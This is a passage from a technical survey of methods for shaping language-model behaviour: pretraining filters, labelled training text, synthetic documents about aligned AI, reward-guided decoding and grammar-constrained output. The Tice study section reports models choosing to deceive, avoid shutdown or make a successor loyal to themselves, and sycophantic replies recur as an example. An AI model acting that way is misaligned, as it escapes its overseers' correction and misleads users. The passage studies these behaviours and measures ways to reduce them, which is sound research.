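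Hacking seems to fall somewhere in between. In October 2026 the Chinese laboratory Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, because it planned to publish the weights and nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that in Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. A rival open model from DeepSeek solved 85.7%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. Removing the material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but took away only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

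The effect was probably this small for two reasons. First, the filter was applied late, unlike the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, and according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company removed the material from the midtraining data and the reinforcement learning tasks. Second, Moonshot kept its general coding tasks. A model that is good at finding bugs in software already has much of what it needs to exploit them, and a more thorough filter would probably have reduced its coding ability.

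### Rewriting and labelling text

O'Brien and colleagues also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology documents to make them false, some subtly and some absurdly, and mixed the results into the last phase of training. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. The researchers suspect that biology-like text helped the models exploit shortcuts in the test, and that rewriting each document separately never gave the models a coherent set of false beliefs. The experiment provides little evidence about milder rewriting, such as turning a flattering reply into an honest one.

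Labelling keeps the unwanted text in the training data but marks it. Keskar and colleagues trained CTRL, a language model released in 2019, on documents that each began with a control code indicating a property such as the document's source. A user could then request a certain kind of text by starting the prompt with its code.

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used the same idea to separate good text from bad. A scoring program rates each sentence or line of the training data. Text that scores above a threshold gets a "good" marker in front of it, and the rest gets a "bad" one. The model then learns to predict the next token as usual, markers included. At decoding time, the developer puts the "good" marker before the first word, and the model continues with the kind of text that followed that marker in training.

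Bayes' rule gives the effect on the probabilities:

P(token | good) = P(token) × P(good | token) / P(good)

Here P(good | token) is the share of sentences starting with that token that the scorer marked as good. In the flawed proof example, "Yes", "No" and "Maybe" have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose that after proofs like this one the scorer marks 10% of sentences starting with "Yes" as good, 90% of those starting with "No" and 50% of those starting with "Maybe". Multiplying each token's probability by its share gives 0.067, 0.216 and 0.045, which add up to 0.328. Dividing each product by that total gives new probabilities of 0.20, 0.66 and 0.14.

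This has the same form as the solution to the reward objective, with P(good | token) in place of exp(reward/β). The model learns it through ordinary prediction, without reinforcement learning. It can also treat sound proofs differently from flawed ones, if the scorer can tell them apart. Korbak and colleagues used much simpler scorers, which detected toxic language, personal information and violations of a Python style guide.

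The models had 124 million parameters and were trained on 3.3 billion tokens. Labelling the training text reduced the average toxicity score of the models' output from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The labelled models were slightly better than standard ones at predicting the last word of a passage, but worse at writing working code. Filtering was also good at preventing unwanted text, but on two of the three tasks it produced the model least similar to GPT-3, and the researchers used similarity to GPT-3 as a stand-in for general ability.

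Using labels from the start of training worked better than adding them later. On personal information, the model with labels throughout training had an average score of 0.0013 (lower is better), compared with 0.0018 for one that had them only in the second half. A model that had them only for the last tenth did worse still. The model with labels throughout was also harder to attack, leaking as much after ten rounds of searching for harmful prompts as a model with late labels did after one.

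Korbak and colleagues conclude that it is better to learn good behaviour from the outset than to learn bad behaviour and unlearn it. But the models with early labels also saw at least twice as much labelled text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. They left out reinforcement learning with a KL penalty because they could not get it to compete with supervised training, so the test did not include the method most developers were adopting. They also measured success with the same scorers that had assigned the labels.

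Labels have another weakness when a model's weights are public. The model has learned to write bad text as well as good, so anyone who runs it can get bad text by starting with the "bad" marker.

### Adding documents about well-behaved AI

Tice and colleagues studied how text about AI affects the models trained on it. Much of that text, from science fiction to safety research, describes AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model that is told it is an AI assistant might then behave the same way, an effect they call self-fulfilling misalignment.

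The researchers trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens of pretraining text and 50 billion of midtraining text. The first used the ordinary data. For the second, they filtered out most discussion of AI, which removed about 9% of the text. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the data, in which AI systems faced high-stakes situations and chose the bad action (for one model) or the good action (for the other). These documents included news articles, research papers and stories, and explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

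The test had 4,174 questions about subjects such as deception, sycophancy and avoiding shutdown, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, the model is designing its successor and must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the questions drawn from articles. The researchers wrote no documents for the questions drawn from textbooks, to see whether the effect would carry over to them. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before post-training.

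| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and worked on both sets of questions. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. The model with added misaligned documents was close to chance (50%) on the article questions, and those documents made no difference on the textbook questions.

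All four models then had the same post-training, with supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations (about 4 billion tokens over two passes) and DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option on 34% of the article questions and the model with aligned documents chose it on 9%, so pretraining still had a large effect. However, the safety examples in post-training were mostly about misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, whereas the test was about AI systems deceiving people or escaping control. Post-training aimed at those risks might have closed much of the gap.

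After post-training, the model trained with added misaligned documents behaved better than the ordinary model, which does not fit well with the idea that bad text has lasting bad effects. Tice and colleagues suggest that more exposure to the unwanted behaviour may have made that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

They also varied when they added the documents. One version received about 500 million tokens of aligned documents only during midtraining, the last 9% of training before post-training. Another received the same amount in a short extra phase at the end, about 1% of the total. Before post-training, these late additions changed behaviour more than spreading documents throughout training did. After post-training, spreading them throughout gave the lowest misalignment rate, 13.2%, but the short final phase reached 15.2% with less than a tenth of the synthetic text.

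This makes the approach much more practical, but it weakens the argument for shaping behaviour while habits form, since most of the benefit came from documents added when pretraining was nearly over. It also suggests that Korbak and colleagues' early labels may have worked better partly because there were more of them.

General ability was modestly lower with aligned documents. Across seven tests, the average score after post-training was 49% for the ordinary model, 45% with aligned documents throughout and 47% with late additions. Some individual losses were larger. With documents throughout, scores fell from 85% to 74% on easy science questions and from 66% to 55% on everyday physical reasoning. The versions with late additions lost 6 points on general knowledge. Tice and colleagues did only one run of each kind, so some of these differences may be noise. It is also unclear how far the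 results apply to larger models, which can do much more than choose between two written options.

### Documents or question-and-answer pairs

If late documents work nearly as well as early ones, the form of the text may matter more than the timing. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) compared documents with question-and-answer pairs of similar content. They studied compassion for animals because ordinary safety training largely ignores it, which makes the effect of new data easier to see.

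The documents looked like institutional reports and policy papers. They described animal welfare as something competent institutions consider and linked it to good results, but contained no instruction to care about animals. In the other dataset, one AI asked a question that invited an uncaring answer and another gave a compassionate one. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on about 2,500 examples of either kind and tested it on 26 questions about situations involving animals.

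The model trained on documents scored 76.8%, and the one trained on question-and-answer pairs scored 40.4%. Both were then trained on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. After 2,500 of these examples the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%, and after 5,000 they were 52.2% and 51.7%, too close to tell apart. Brazilek and Tidmarsh still conclude that the effect of training on documents was more robust to later training, but the advantage disappeared after much less post-training than a commercial model receives.

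The first comparison was also uneven, because the documents contained 5.12 million tokens that counted towards training, about 27 times the 0.19 million in the answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and graded the test. In another experiment, documents from Gemini produced higher scores than documents from Claude or Grok, which may only reflect the grader's bias towards a familiar style.

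There was some evidence of wider effects. Models trained on the animal documents showed more compassion towards people than models trained on documents about urban density, and the difference remained after later fine-tuning. Documents that presented compassion as a natural trait of AI assistants also worked better than documents that never mentioned AI. *Alignment Pretraining* reports a similar result, and model spec midtraining applies the same idea to documents about a developer's written specification.

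The two studies had different results on whether the effect lasts. Brazilek and Tidmarsh point out that they started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions, while Tice and colleagues added their documents before any post-training. In that respect, the animal study is closer to late fine-tuning than to midtraining. The amounts of text also differed enormously, so the order of training is only one possible explanation for the different results.

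### The cost of deciding early

A developer who shapes pretraining has to decide what behaviour it wants before anyone has used the model. If users later complain about flattery, correcting this through the pretraining data means repeating the largest stage of training. Each run in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or ten days on 80 GPUs. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as those models, so nobody is likely to repeat its pretraining just to test a new set of documents.

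Filtering can also remove useful knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues added the classifier for the last 50 billion tokens, the share of documents removed fell from 9.4% to 5.0%, so nearly half of the documents the term list had caught were acceptable. Even text that really is about dangerous biology can be valuable to people who work on vaccines.

A filtered model lacks the knowledge no matter who is using it, so its developer can't unlock that knowledge for vetted partners the way Anthropic does with Claude Mythos 5. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a model that can look up the missing material in a restricted database. This relies on the model's ability to learn from its prompt, and it works only while the developer controls access to both the model and the database.

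Synthetic documents are more flexible than filtering because a developer can add them during midtraining and, if they don't work, start again from the same pretrained model. Filtering to remove knowledge is harder to postpone, since a model already trained on the text would have to unlearn it.

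## The case for scoring candidate words or replies during decoding

A developer can change what users see without changing a trained model's weights. The model generates several candidate words or replies, and a separate program, the scorer, selects among them.

The main attraction of scoring during decoding is flexibility. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi et al., 2026) argues that retraining is expensive and that a developer may have to repeat it for each new application, group of users or safety requirement. A scorer is separate from the model, so one frozen model could serve a school tutoring service and a novelist, with a different scorer for each. The program can set the scorer's strength for each request, and setting it to zero immediately restores the model's original behaviour.

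Chittepu and colleagues use two scorers, one for helpfulness and one for harm, and rank replies by helpfulness minus λ times harm. To choose λ, they search on a small set of prompts for the value that keeps average harm at a chosen limit. If the limit changes, they repeat the search but do not modify the model.

### Choosing among finished replies

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest version. Suppose 10% of a model's replies to the flawed proof point out the mistake, and the scorer always ranks those replies highest. The chance that none of 16 independent replies points out the mistake is 0.9^16, or 0.19, so best-of-16 gives the user a good reply about 81% of the time. It also takes 16 times as much computation to generate the replies. If only 1% of replies were good, 16 replies would include a good one just 15% of the time, and reaching 81% would take about 168 replies.

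Real results can fall well short of this arithmetic. On one unfamiliar dataset in Janiak and colleagues' comparison, the model still answered 74% of harmful requests with best-of-16, down from 91% without it. If the scorer had been perfect and the model equally likely to refuse every prompt, the share would have fallen to about 23%, so either the model almost never refused some of the prompts or the scorer often chose a harmful answer when a refusal was available.

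Best-of-n also limits how far the replies can move from those of the frozen model:

KL(best-of-n, frozen model) ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

The derivation uses each possible reply's rank u, the share of the model's own replies that score lower. A single draw from the model is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1. Best-of-n picks a reply with rank u only if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, so that reply is n × u^(n−1) times as likely as it is in a single draw. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the chosen replies. The average of ln u over those replies is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

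The bound is 1.84 nats at n = 16 and 3.17 at n = 64, so quadrupling the number of replies adds only 1.33 nats. The true divergence is smaller when replies tie. In the example with 10% good replies, the scorer only separates good from bad, so many replies tie and the divergence at n = 16 is 1.42 nats.

The same factor can be written as n × exp((n − 1) × ln u), which has the form of the KL-regularised solution in reward training, with ln u as the reward and 1/(n − 1) as β. Best-of-16 therefore samples from the distribution that an ideal training run would reach with that reward and a β of 1/15.

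Best-of-n gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the decoding methods that Chittepu and colleagues tested, and it came close to models fine-tuned on preferences.

If a developer knows that the product will use best-of-n, it can also train the model for that. For example, one model's replies might always have a quality of 0.5, while another's have a quality of 1 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. The first is better if users get a single draw, and ordinary reward training would favour it. But with best-of-16 and a good scorer, the second produces a perfect reply 97% of the time.

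InfAlign, which Balashankar and colleagues at Google introduced in 2024, addresses this mismatch. It replaces each reward with the reply's rank among the reference model's replies to that prompt, then reshapes the ranks to suit the decoding method. For best-of-n, the reshaping puts extra weight on the top ranks, because only the best draw reaches the user. Reinforcement learning with the usual KL penalty then uses the reshaped rewards. The same approach can prepare a model for an attacker who tries n times and keeps the worst reply. InfAlign loses the advantage of leaving the weights unchanged, but it shows that the best weights depend on the decoding method.

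### Scoring one token at a time

Best-of-n wastes a lot of work, since it finishes replies that went wrong in the first sentence. Token-level methods score the candidates for each next token instead. Chittepu and colleagues give the general rule:

score(token) = ln P(token) + w × r(text so far, with the token added)

Here w is the weight on the scorer and r is the predicted reward. Applying softmax gives the same KL-regularised solution, but for one token at a time, with w equal to 1/β.

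The difficult term is r, because reward models learn from complete replies, and a fragment such as "Your proof is" could lead to a good reply or a bad one. The scorer therefore needs a value function. Like the value model in PPO, this function predicts the average final reward from partway through a reply. Here it assumes that the frozen model writes the rest.

Suppose a reply to the flawed proof earns 1 if it catches the mistake and 0 if it doesn't. If the model catches it 10% of the time after "Yes" (as in "Yes, apart from line 3"), 90% after "No" and 50% after "Maybe", the values of these words are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5. Adding the values to the logits with a weight of 2 changes the logits from 2, 1 and 0 to 2.2, 2.8 and 1, and the probabilities from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.32, 0.58 and 0.10. With a weight of 5, the probability of "No" rises to 0.91. If the next user's proof is sound, "Yes"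 has a high value and the same rule favours it, whereas the fixed penalty on "Yes" would still make it less likely.

The rule above only approximates the target for whole replies. It multiplies each token's probability by exp(w × average final reward), while the exact calculation uses the average of exp(w × final reward) over all the ways the reply could continue. In the example, the exact probabilities are 0.35, 0.53 and 0.12, so the rule is close but gives slightly too little probability to "Yes" and "Maybe". Such errors can add up over a long reply, and nobody can compute the exact average for a real model.

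Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, start from the same target but add a vector to the model's activations just before it computes the logits. They adjust the vector for each prompt over several rounds of sampling. They note that such edits may be unable to produce the target distribution exactly. Even so, with as many candidate replies as best-of-n, their method achieved the highest average reward in six of seven tests.

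### Learning what unfinished text is worth

ARGS (alignment as reward-guided search; Khanov and colleagues, 2024) avoids training a value function by giving an unfinished reply to an ordinary reward model as if it were complete. In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ARGS on a small pretrained model, Qwen3-1.7B. On ordinary requests, the average score from a separate reward model fell from 1.81 to −9.57 with ARGS, but rose to 5.53 with their own trained value model.

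Researchers usually train a value model on finished replies, teaching it to predict each reply's final score from every point in the reply. Hu and colleagues found that this pushes all the predictions within a reply towards the same number, which makes them little use for choosing between tokens. They instead required only the average of the predictions to match the final score. A correct average does not guarantee that each prediction is right, so they tested the model on replies they had deliberately damaged, for instance by inserting "Banana elephant purple." The new value model gave clearly lower values to the damaged passage in 84% to 93% of cases, depending on the model and the data.

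Mudgal and colleagues' controlled decoding, from 2023, is the standard method that uses a trained value function. It samples replies from the frozen model, scores them, trains the value function on the results and uses that function to reweight tokens. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* that it worked on one model and failed on another. On Qwen3-8B it raised average reward from 2.76 to 3.09 on one dataset and from 2.95 to 3.10 on a second. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the replies got worse with one reward model as the value function's weight increased, and the best gain with another was 0.06, which the researchers considered noise. Doubling the training data and trying other network designs and learning rates made no real difference.

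ARGS did improve the same Llama model, from −0.24 to 1.87 on the first dataset, which suggests that the scorer's aim was achievable and that the value function was the weak part. Wang and colleagues suspect that their value function, a small network that took the last layer of activations as input, did not generalise to new prompts. Hu and colleagues used a value model as large as the language model and, for the Llama family, started it from a trained reward model. They saw gains on Llama models, including post-trained ones. The two studies also disagree about ARGS, perhaps partly because Wang and colleagues mostly measured success with the reward model that had guided the decoding, while Hu and colleagues used a different one.

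Wang and colleagues also look for rewards that overcome the original model's bias, which the target partly keeps. In their example, a model gives a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values these at 1 and 2. Using those values as rewards, with a weight of 1, raises the neutral answer's share to only 23%. Changing the rewards to 0 and 3 raises it to 69%. The researchers prove that when rewards must stay between zero and a fixed maximum, it is best to give the maximum to every reply above a prompt-dependent threshold and zero to every reply below it. A smoothed version of this rule raised two of controlled decoding's results on Qwen3-8B, from 3.09 to 3.23 and from 3.10 to 3.37.

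### Classifiers, experts and word lists

Steering a frozen model with a second model is an older idea than chatbots. PPLM, which Dathathri and colleagues published in 2020, used a classifier to adjust the model's activations at every step. Two methods from 2021 reweighted the candidate tokens instead. In FUDGE, Yang and Klein trained a classifier to predict from unfinished text whether the finished text would have a wanted property, which makes it an early value function. GeDi, from Krause and colleagues, used a smaller language model trained with control codes. It compared how likely the text was under the wanted and unwanted codes, and applied Bayes' rule to each candidate token. Korbak and colleagues' "good" markers build the same calculation into the weights, while GeDi does it during decoding.

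DExperts, which Liu and colleagues also published in 2021, needs no classifier. It uses two extra language models, an expert trained on text with the wanted property and an anti-expert trained on text with the opposite property:

new logit = base logit + α × (expert logit − anti-expert logit)

Suppose the expert was trained on candid reviews and the anti-expert on flattering ones. For "Yes", "No" and "Maybe", the expert's logits are 0, 2 and 1 and the anti-expert's are 2, 0 and 1, so the differences are −2, 2 and 0. Multiplying these by an α of 0.5 and adding them to the base model's logits changes those from 2, 1 and 0 to 1, 2 and 0, which swaps the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Whatever the expert and the anti-expert share, such as grammar, cancels out in the subtraction.

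In terms of probabilities, the formula multiplies each token's original probability by (P_expert / P_anti-expert)^α and rescales the results. The logarithm of that ratio takes the place of the predicted reward, much as the ratio of two models' probabilities gives the implied reward in DPO. But the method requires training two more models and running them at every token, and both must use the same set of tokens as the base model.

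*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) replaces the extra models with a table of token scores. Each score measures how much more often a token appears in text with the wanted property, such as simple English, than in other text. At each step, the program takes the model's 100 most likely tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest scores, which makes each about 4.5 times as likely relative to the rest.

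In one test, the pretrained model Llama 3.1 8B rewrote news articles at one of three reading levels, and GPT-4o judged the level of the result. The rewritten text matched the intended level 85% of the time, compared with 37% for prompting, 39% for GeDi and 35% for DExperts, all close to the 33% expected by chance. For politeness, the match rate was 77%, compared with 57% for prompting, 22% for GeDi and 69% for DExperts. The strength of the adjustment must be chosen carefully, because accuracy on reading levels was 65% with 1.0 added to the logits, peaked at 1.5 and fell again at 2.0 as the program forced in words that did not fit.

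As in the InstructGPT test, prompting was a weak baseline because the models had no post-training. Reading level and politeness also depend heavily on word choice. A table like this gives each token the same number in every conversation, so it could make a model sound less flattering but could not help it recognise which proofs are wrong.

### Intervening less often

Steering every token takes a lot of computation and can spoil text that was already fine. Hu and colleagues therefore use the value model only where the next token is uncertain, as measured by the entropy of the language model's next-token distribution. Entropy is the sum of −P × ln P over all tokens. It is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens.

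The best results usually came from steering between 20% and 80% of tokens, and steering more than that often made the replies worse. Steering the same share of tokens chosen at random worked less well, so it matters which tokens are steered. The uncertain tokens were mostly near the start of replies to harmful requests, but were spread more evenly through replies to ordinary ones.

Hu and colleagues also report that pretrained Qwen3 models with sparse steering matched or beat fully post-trained ones on most tests. On harmful requests, for example, GPT-4o gave the pretrained Qwen3-4B 6.6 out of ten, the steered one 9.3 and the post-trained one 8.8. But for Llama-3.2-3B the same three scores were 1.5, 5.3 and 9.0. The difference may be due to chatbot text in Qwen3-4B's pretraining data. In one reply to a request for help with hacking, the unsteered model refused and described itself as "an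 AI language model programmed by OpenAI", which suggests that it had already seen a good deal of such text. Llama's pretrained model tended to ramble or repeat the question. Steering seems able to replace post-training only when the model has already learned much of what post-training teaches.

Entropy is also an imperfect guide to where a reply may go wrong. The best threshold was typically about 1, but the distribution for the flawed proof (0.67, 0.24 and 0.09) has an entropy of 0.83, so the program would leave the sycophantic "Yes" alone. This kind of correction would miss sycophantic replies more often when the model is confident in them.

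*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) uses the value function itself to decide when to intervene. The value is the probability that the reply will end up safe if the frozen model finishes it. The method draws a token, keeps it if the value is above a threshold c, and otherwise draws again. If every draw in a batch fails, it takes the one with the highest value. Tokens that pass keep their probabilities relative to one another.

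If we count an acceptable reply to the proof as safe, a filter with a threshold of 0.3 removes "Yes", which has a value of 0.1, and leaves "No" with a probability of 0.73 and "Maybe" with 0.27. An outright ban on "Yes" gives the same probabilities, but the filter would allow "Yes" for a sound proof.

The threshold also limits needless interventions, meaning changes to replies that would have been safe anyway. For a prompt where the frozen model is safe with probability p, the share of safe replies that the filter disturbs is at most

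c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p

With c at 0.3 and p at 0.9, the bound is under 5%. It works because the value seldom falls very low during a reply that ends safely. The bound is much weaker for prompts that the model usually gets wrong, such as the flawed proof, where p is about 0.33 and the bound is 86%. It also assumes that the values are exact. For estimated values, Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold using a separate collection of safe replies, and the rate of needless interventions stayed close to the level they had chosen.

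On three sets of safety prompts, the filter raised the share of harmless replies from 84%, 76% and 86% to about 93% on each. Controlled decoding reached 91%, 80% and 89%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to controlled decoding, which the researchers ran at the lowest of the five strengths they had tried elsewhere, to match a condition in their theory. The same Llama model both labelled the value function's training data and judged the results. The filter's clearer advantage is that its replies stayed closer to the originals than those of any other steering method in the study, with about the same helpfulness.

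### Time, memory and access

The compute required depends on how many candidates the scorer must evaluate. Hu and colleagues score ten candidates per token with a value model as large as the language model, so steering every token takes about ten times as much compute as ordinary decoding. Steering only a fifth of the tokens takes roughly twice as much compute as ordinary decoding, and it matched best-of-8 in most tests. Combining this sparse steering with best-of-n cut sampling time on Qwen3-1.7B from 58.5 to 10.7 seconds at equal quality, but raised memory use from 4.2 to 8.9 gigabytes because the value model must also be loaded.

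Scoring more candidates does not always help. When Wang and colleagues doubled the candidates per token in ARGS from 10 to 20, the time per reply rose from 29.5 to 54.7 seconds, but the average reward stayed about the same.

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, timed several methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. CARDS builds a reply in segments and redraws the ones that score badly. Their own method, GGRO, uses the reward model's gradients to choose a token to insert at uncertain points. The table gives the minutes each method needed for 100 prompts, its helpfulness rating out of ten from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Without steering, the model scored 8.03 for helpfulness and 44.1% on MMLU-Pro.

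| Method | Minutes, short replies | Minutes, MMLU-Pro | Helpfulness | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 212 | 1,455 | 8.12 | 51.4% |
| Best-of-64 | 201 | 1,293 | 8.67 | 52.5% |
| CARDS | 92 | 528 | 8.41 | 50.3% |
| GGRO | 252 | 367 | 8.75 | 54.0% |

Best-of-64 took almost 13 minutes per question on MMLU-Pro, where answers are long. That would be far too slow for a chatbot on the same hardware, although a company with enough machines could generate the 64 replies in parallel. The problem is worse with current models that reason at length before answering, because best-of-n repeats the reasoning for each reply. Accuracy also rose and then fell as the number of replies grew, which Lin and Zhang attribute to high scores for answers that only look right.

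Some of these methods need more access to the model than many users have. ARGS, DExperts and An and colleagues' table need the logits, and Einbinder and colleagues' value function needs the model's activations. Best-of-n needs only finished replies, so a company that rents a closed model can use it. It would work even with the version of Anthropic's API that rejects temperature settings, because repeated requests still give different replies.

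## The case for hard rules on what the model can output

Training and prompting can make an unwanted token very unlikely, but some chance of it appearing remains because softmax gives every token a probability above zero. A scorer usually leaves some chance too. A hard rule removes the forbidden token before the program chooses, so the token cannot appear, however a user words the request.

Hard rules matter most when another program reads the reply. Companies often connect models to software that expects JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields, and a missing bracket can make that software fail. In 2023 OpenAI introduced a JSON mode, which made valid JSON more likely but did not ensure that the reply had the right fields. In August 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* announced a stricter version, in which the developer supplies a schema that lists the fields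 a reply must have and the type of each value. On OpenAI's own test of complex schemas, the older model gpt-4-0613 scored less than 40%. A new version of GPT-4o, trained to follow schemas, scored 93%, and adding a hard rule raised that to 100%. At a 93% success rate, an application that needs ten valid replies in a row would get them only 48% of the time, assuming failures are independent.

Support for such rules is now routine. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) lists several major frameworks for running models that have it built in. The APIs for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast also let the researchers enforce JSON, but no other format.

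### From a schema to a list of legal tokens

Researchers call the method grammar-constrained decoding. A grammar is a set of rules that defines which strings are valid. Suppose a company wants each proof judged in a single field, "verdict", whose value must be "sound" or "flawed". Ignoring spaces, the only valid replies are {"verdict":"sound"} and {"verdict":"flawed"}.

1. The program converts the schema into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. Each state marks a position in the reply, such as the point just after the colon.
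2. For the current state, it lists every token that could still lead to a valid reply. At the start, an opening brace is legal and "Sure" is not.
3. It masks all the other tokens by setting their logits to minus infinity, which makes their probabilities zero.
4. Softmax rescales the remaining probabilities, as it does after top-k. The program samples a token, moves the automaton to its next state and repeats the process.

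As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the program can work out the legal tokens for each state once per schema, so each step needs only a quick lookup.

An automaton with a fixed number of states can't track brackets nested to arbitrary depth. So OpenAI converts schemas into context-free grammars, whose rules can refer to themselves and can therefore describe structures such as a menu that contains other menus. Checking output against these grammars requires an automaton with a stack, which records what is still open.

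The guarantee covers only finished replies. OpenAI warns that a reply cut off at its length limit can break the schema, and OpenAI also lets the model refuse unsafe requests instead of filling in the fields. In Lee and colleagues' tests, enforcing a format raised the share of valid replies from 56% to 92%, which left 8% invalid.

### Tokens, characters and speed

Grammars describe characters and symbols, but models write tokens, which often don't line up with them. One token may contain both a brace and a quotation mark, while another contains only part of a word. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small formal language with operators named bvand, bvlshr and bvor. After the model writes "b" and then "v", all three are still possible, so the program enforcing the grammar must track its position inside the unfinished word. Handling this badly can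 push the model into splitting words in unusual ways, and *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that such mismatches can significantly lower accuracy.

Grammar-constrained decoding used to be slow. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* reports that earlier tools either took more than a second per token or needed more than 30 minutes to prepare a grammar. Newer tools are much faster. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested two of them on five small models. XGrammar prepared a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and slowed generation by less than 4%. Outlines took 2 to 5 seconds on average to prepare a schema and slowed four of the models by 9% to 13%. Both add far less computation than best-of-16.

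### How masking distorts the model's choices

Masking can change what a reply means. Suppose a form accepts only the single word "Yes" or "No", and a model is judging the flawed proof. Without masking, the model starts with "Yes" 90% of the time, but it stops there in only 1% of those cases because it nearly always adds something like "apart from line 3". It starts with "No" 10% of the time and stops there in 90% of those cases.

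Without a mask, the model writes a plain "Yes" in 0.9% of its replies (0.90 × 0.01) and a plain "No" in 9% (0.10 × 0.90), so "No" makes up about 91% of the valid replies (0.09/0.099). With the mask, the program picks "Yes" 90% of the time, because either word can begin a valid reply and the mask allows both. After that first word, the mask blocks everything except stopping.

| First word | How often the model picks it | Chance of a valid ending | Share with masking | Correct share |
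|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 90% | 1% | 90% | 9% |
| "No" | 10% | 90% | 10% | 91% |

With the mask, nine in ten users get an unqualified "Yes", which the model would almost never have written otherwise, and they never see the words that pointed to the mistake.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, found the same effect in a real model. They asked Mixtral for a string of 0s and 1s ending in 1, which it wrote about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and the five-digit strings starting with 1. With this grammar, only 30% of the strings ended in 1, because whenever the model started with 0, it had to write 00000.

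### Grammar-aligned decoding

The simplest correction is to let the model write freely and throw away invalid replies. This produces valid replies in exactly the right proportions and doesn't need access to the logits. But in the form example it would take about ten attempts per answer, and with a strict grammar and a long reply, almost every attempt would fail.

Park and colleagues' alternative is grammar-aligned decoding, which aims for the same proportions one token at a time:

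corrected P(token) = P(token) × c(text so far, with the token added) / total over all tokens

Here c is the chance that the model would finish with a valid reply if unconstrained. It is a value function like those used to score unfinished replies, with a reward of 1 for valid text and 0 for anything else. Ordinary masking treats c as 1 whenever it is above zero. Using the true values, 0.01 for "Yes" and 0.90 for "No", gives the correct 91%.

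Nobody can compute c exactly for a real model and grammar, so Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, estimates it from past samples. It starts with ordinary masking. The first time it writes "Yes", it records that 99% of the probability at the next step was on illegal tokens, and lowers c for "Yes" from 1 to 0.01. On the next attempt, it picks "No" with probability 0.10/(0.10 + 0.009), or 92%. Once it has also sampled a "No", it reaches the correct 91%.

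Park and colleagues prove that ASAp's estimates converge to the true values, but convergence can be very slow. Özgü and colleagues ran it for 100 samples on each of 14 grammars, and on 11 of them its results were further from the correct distribution than those of plain masking. It also took 16.6 seconds per sample, compared with 3.0 for masking. With a full grammar for database queries, one sample took about 84 minutes.

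SHIM uses a small predictor trained in advance on 1,000 unconstrained replies from the model for each grammar. The predictor estimates how likely a reply is to turn out valid, given the automaton's position and the candidate token. Adding the logarithm of that estimate to each legal token's logit brought the output closer to the correct distribution on 12 of the 14 grammars. The simpler version of SHIM took 2.5 seconds per sample, less than masking, probably because it avoided openings that forced long endings. It did less well on database queries, where masking was still better on one of four. SHIM also needs new training for each grammar and model, so it suits a company that uses the same schema many times.

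*GrammarRL* (2026) instead changes the weights, using reinforcement learning with the mask switched on so that the model adapts to it.

### Do format rules harm reasoning?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that formats such as JSON significantly lowered scores on reasoning tasks and that stricter formats generally did more harm. One cause was the order of the fields. When GPT-3.5 Turbo had to join the last letters of several words in JSON mode, it always filled in the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so it answered before reasoning. On classification tasks, JSON mode did about as well as free text or better.

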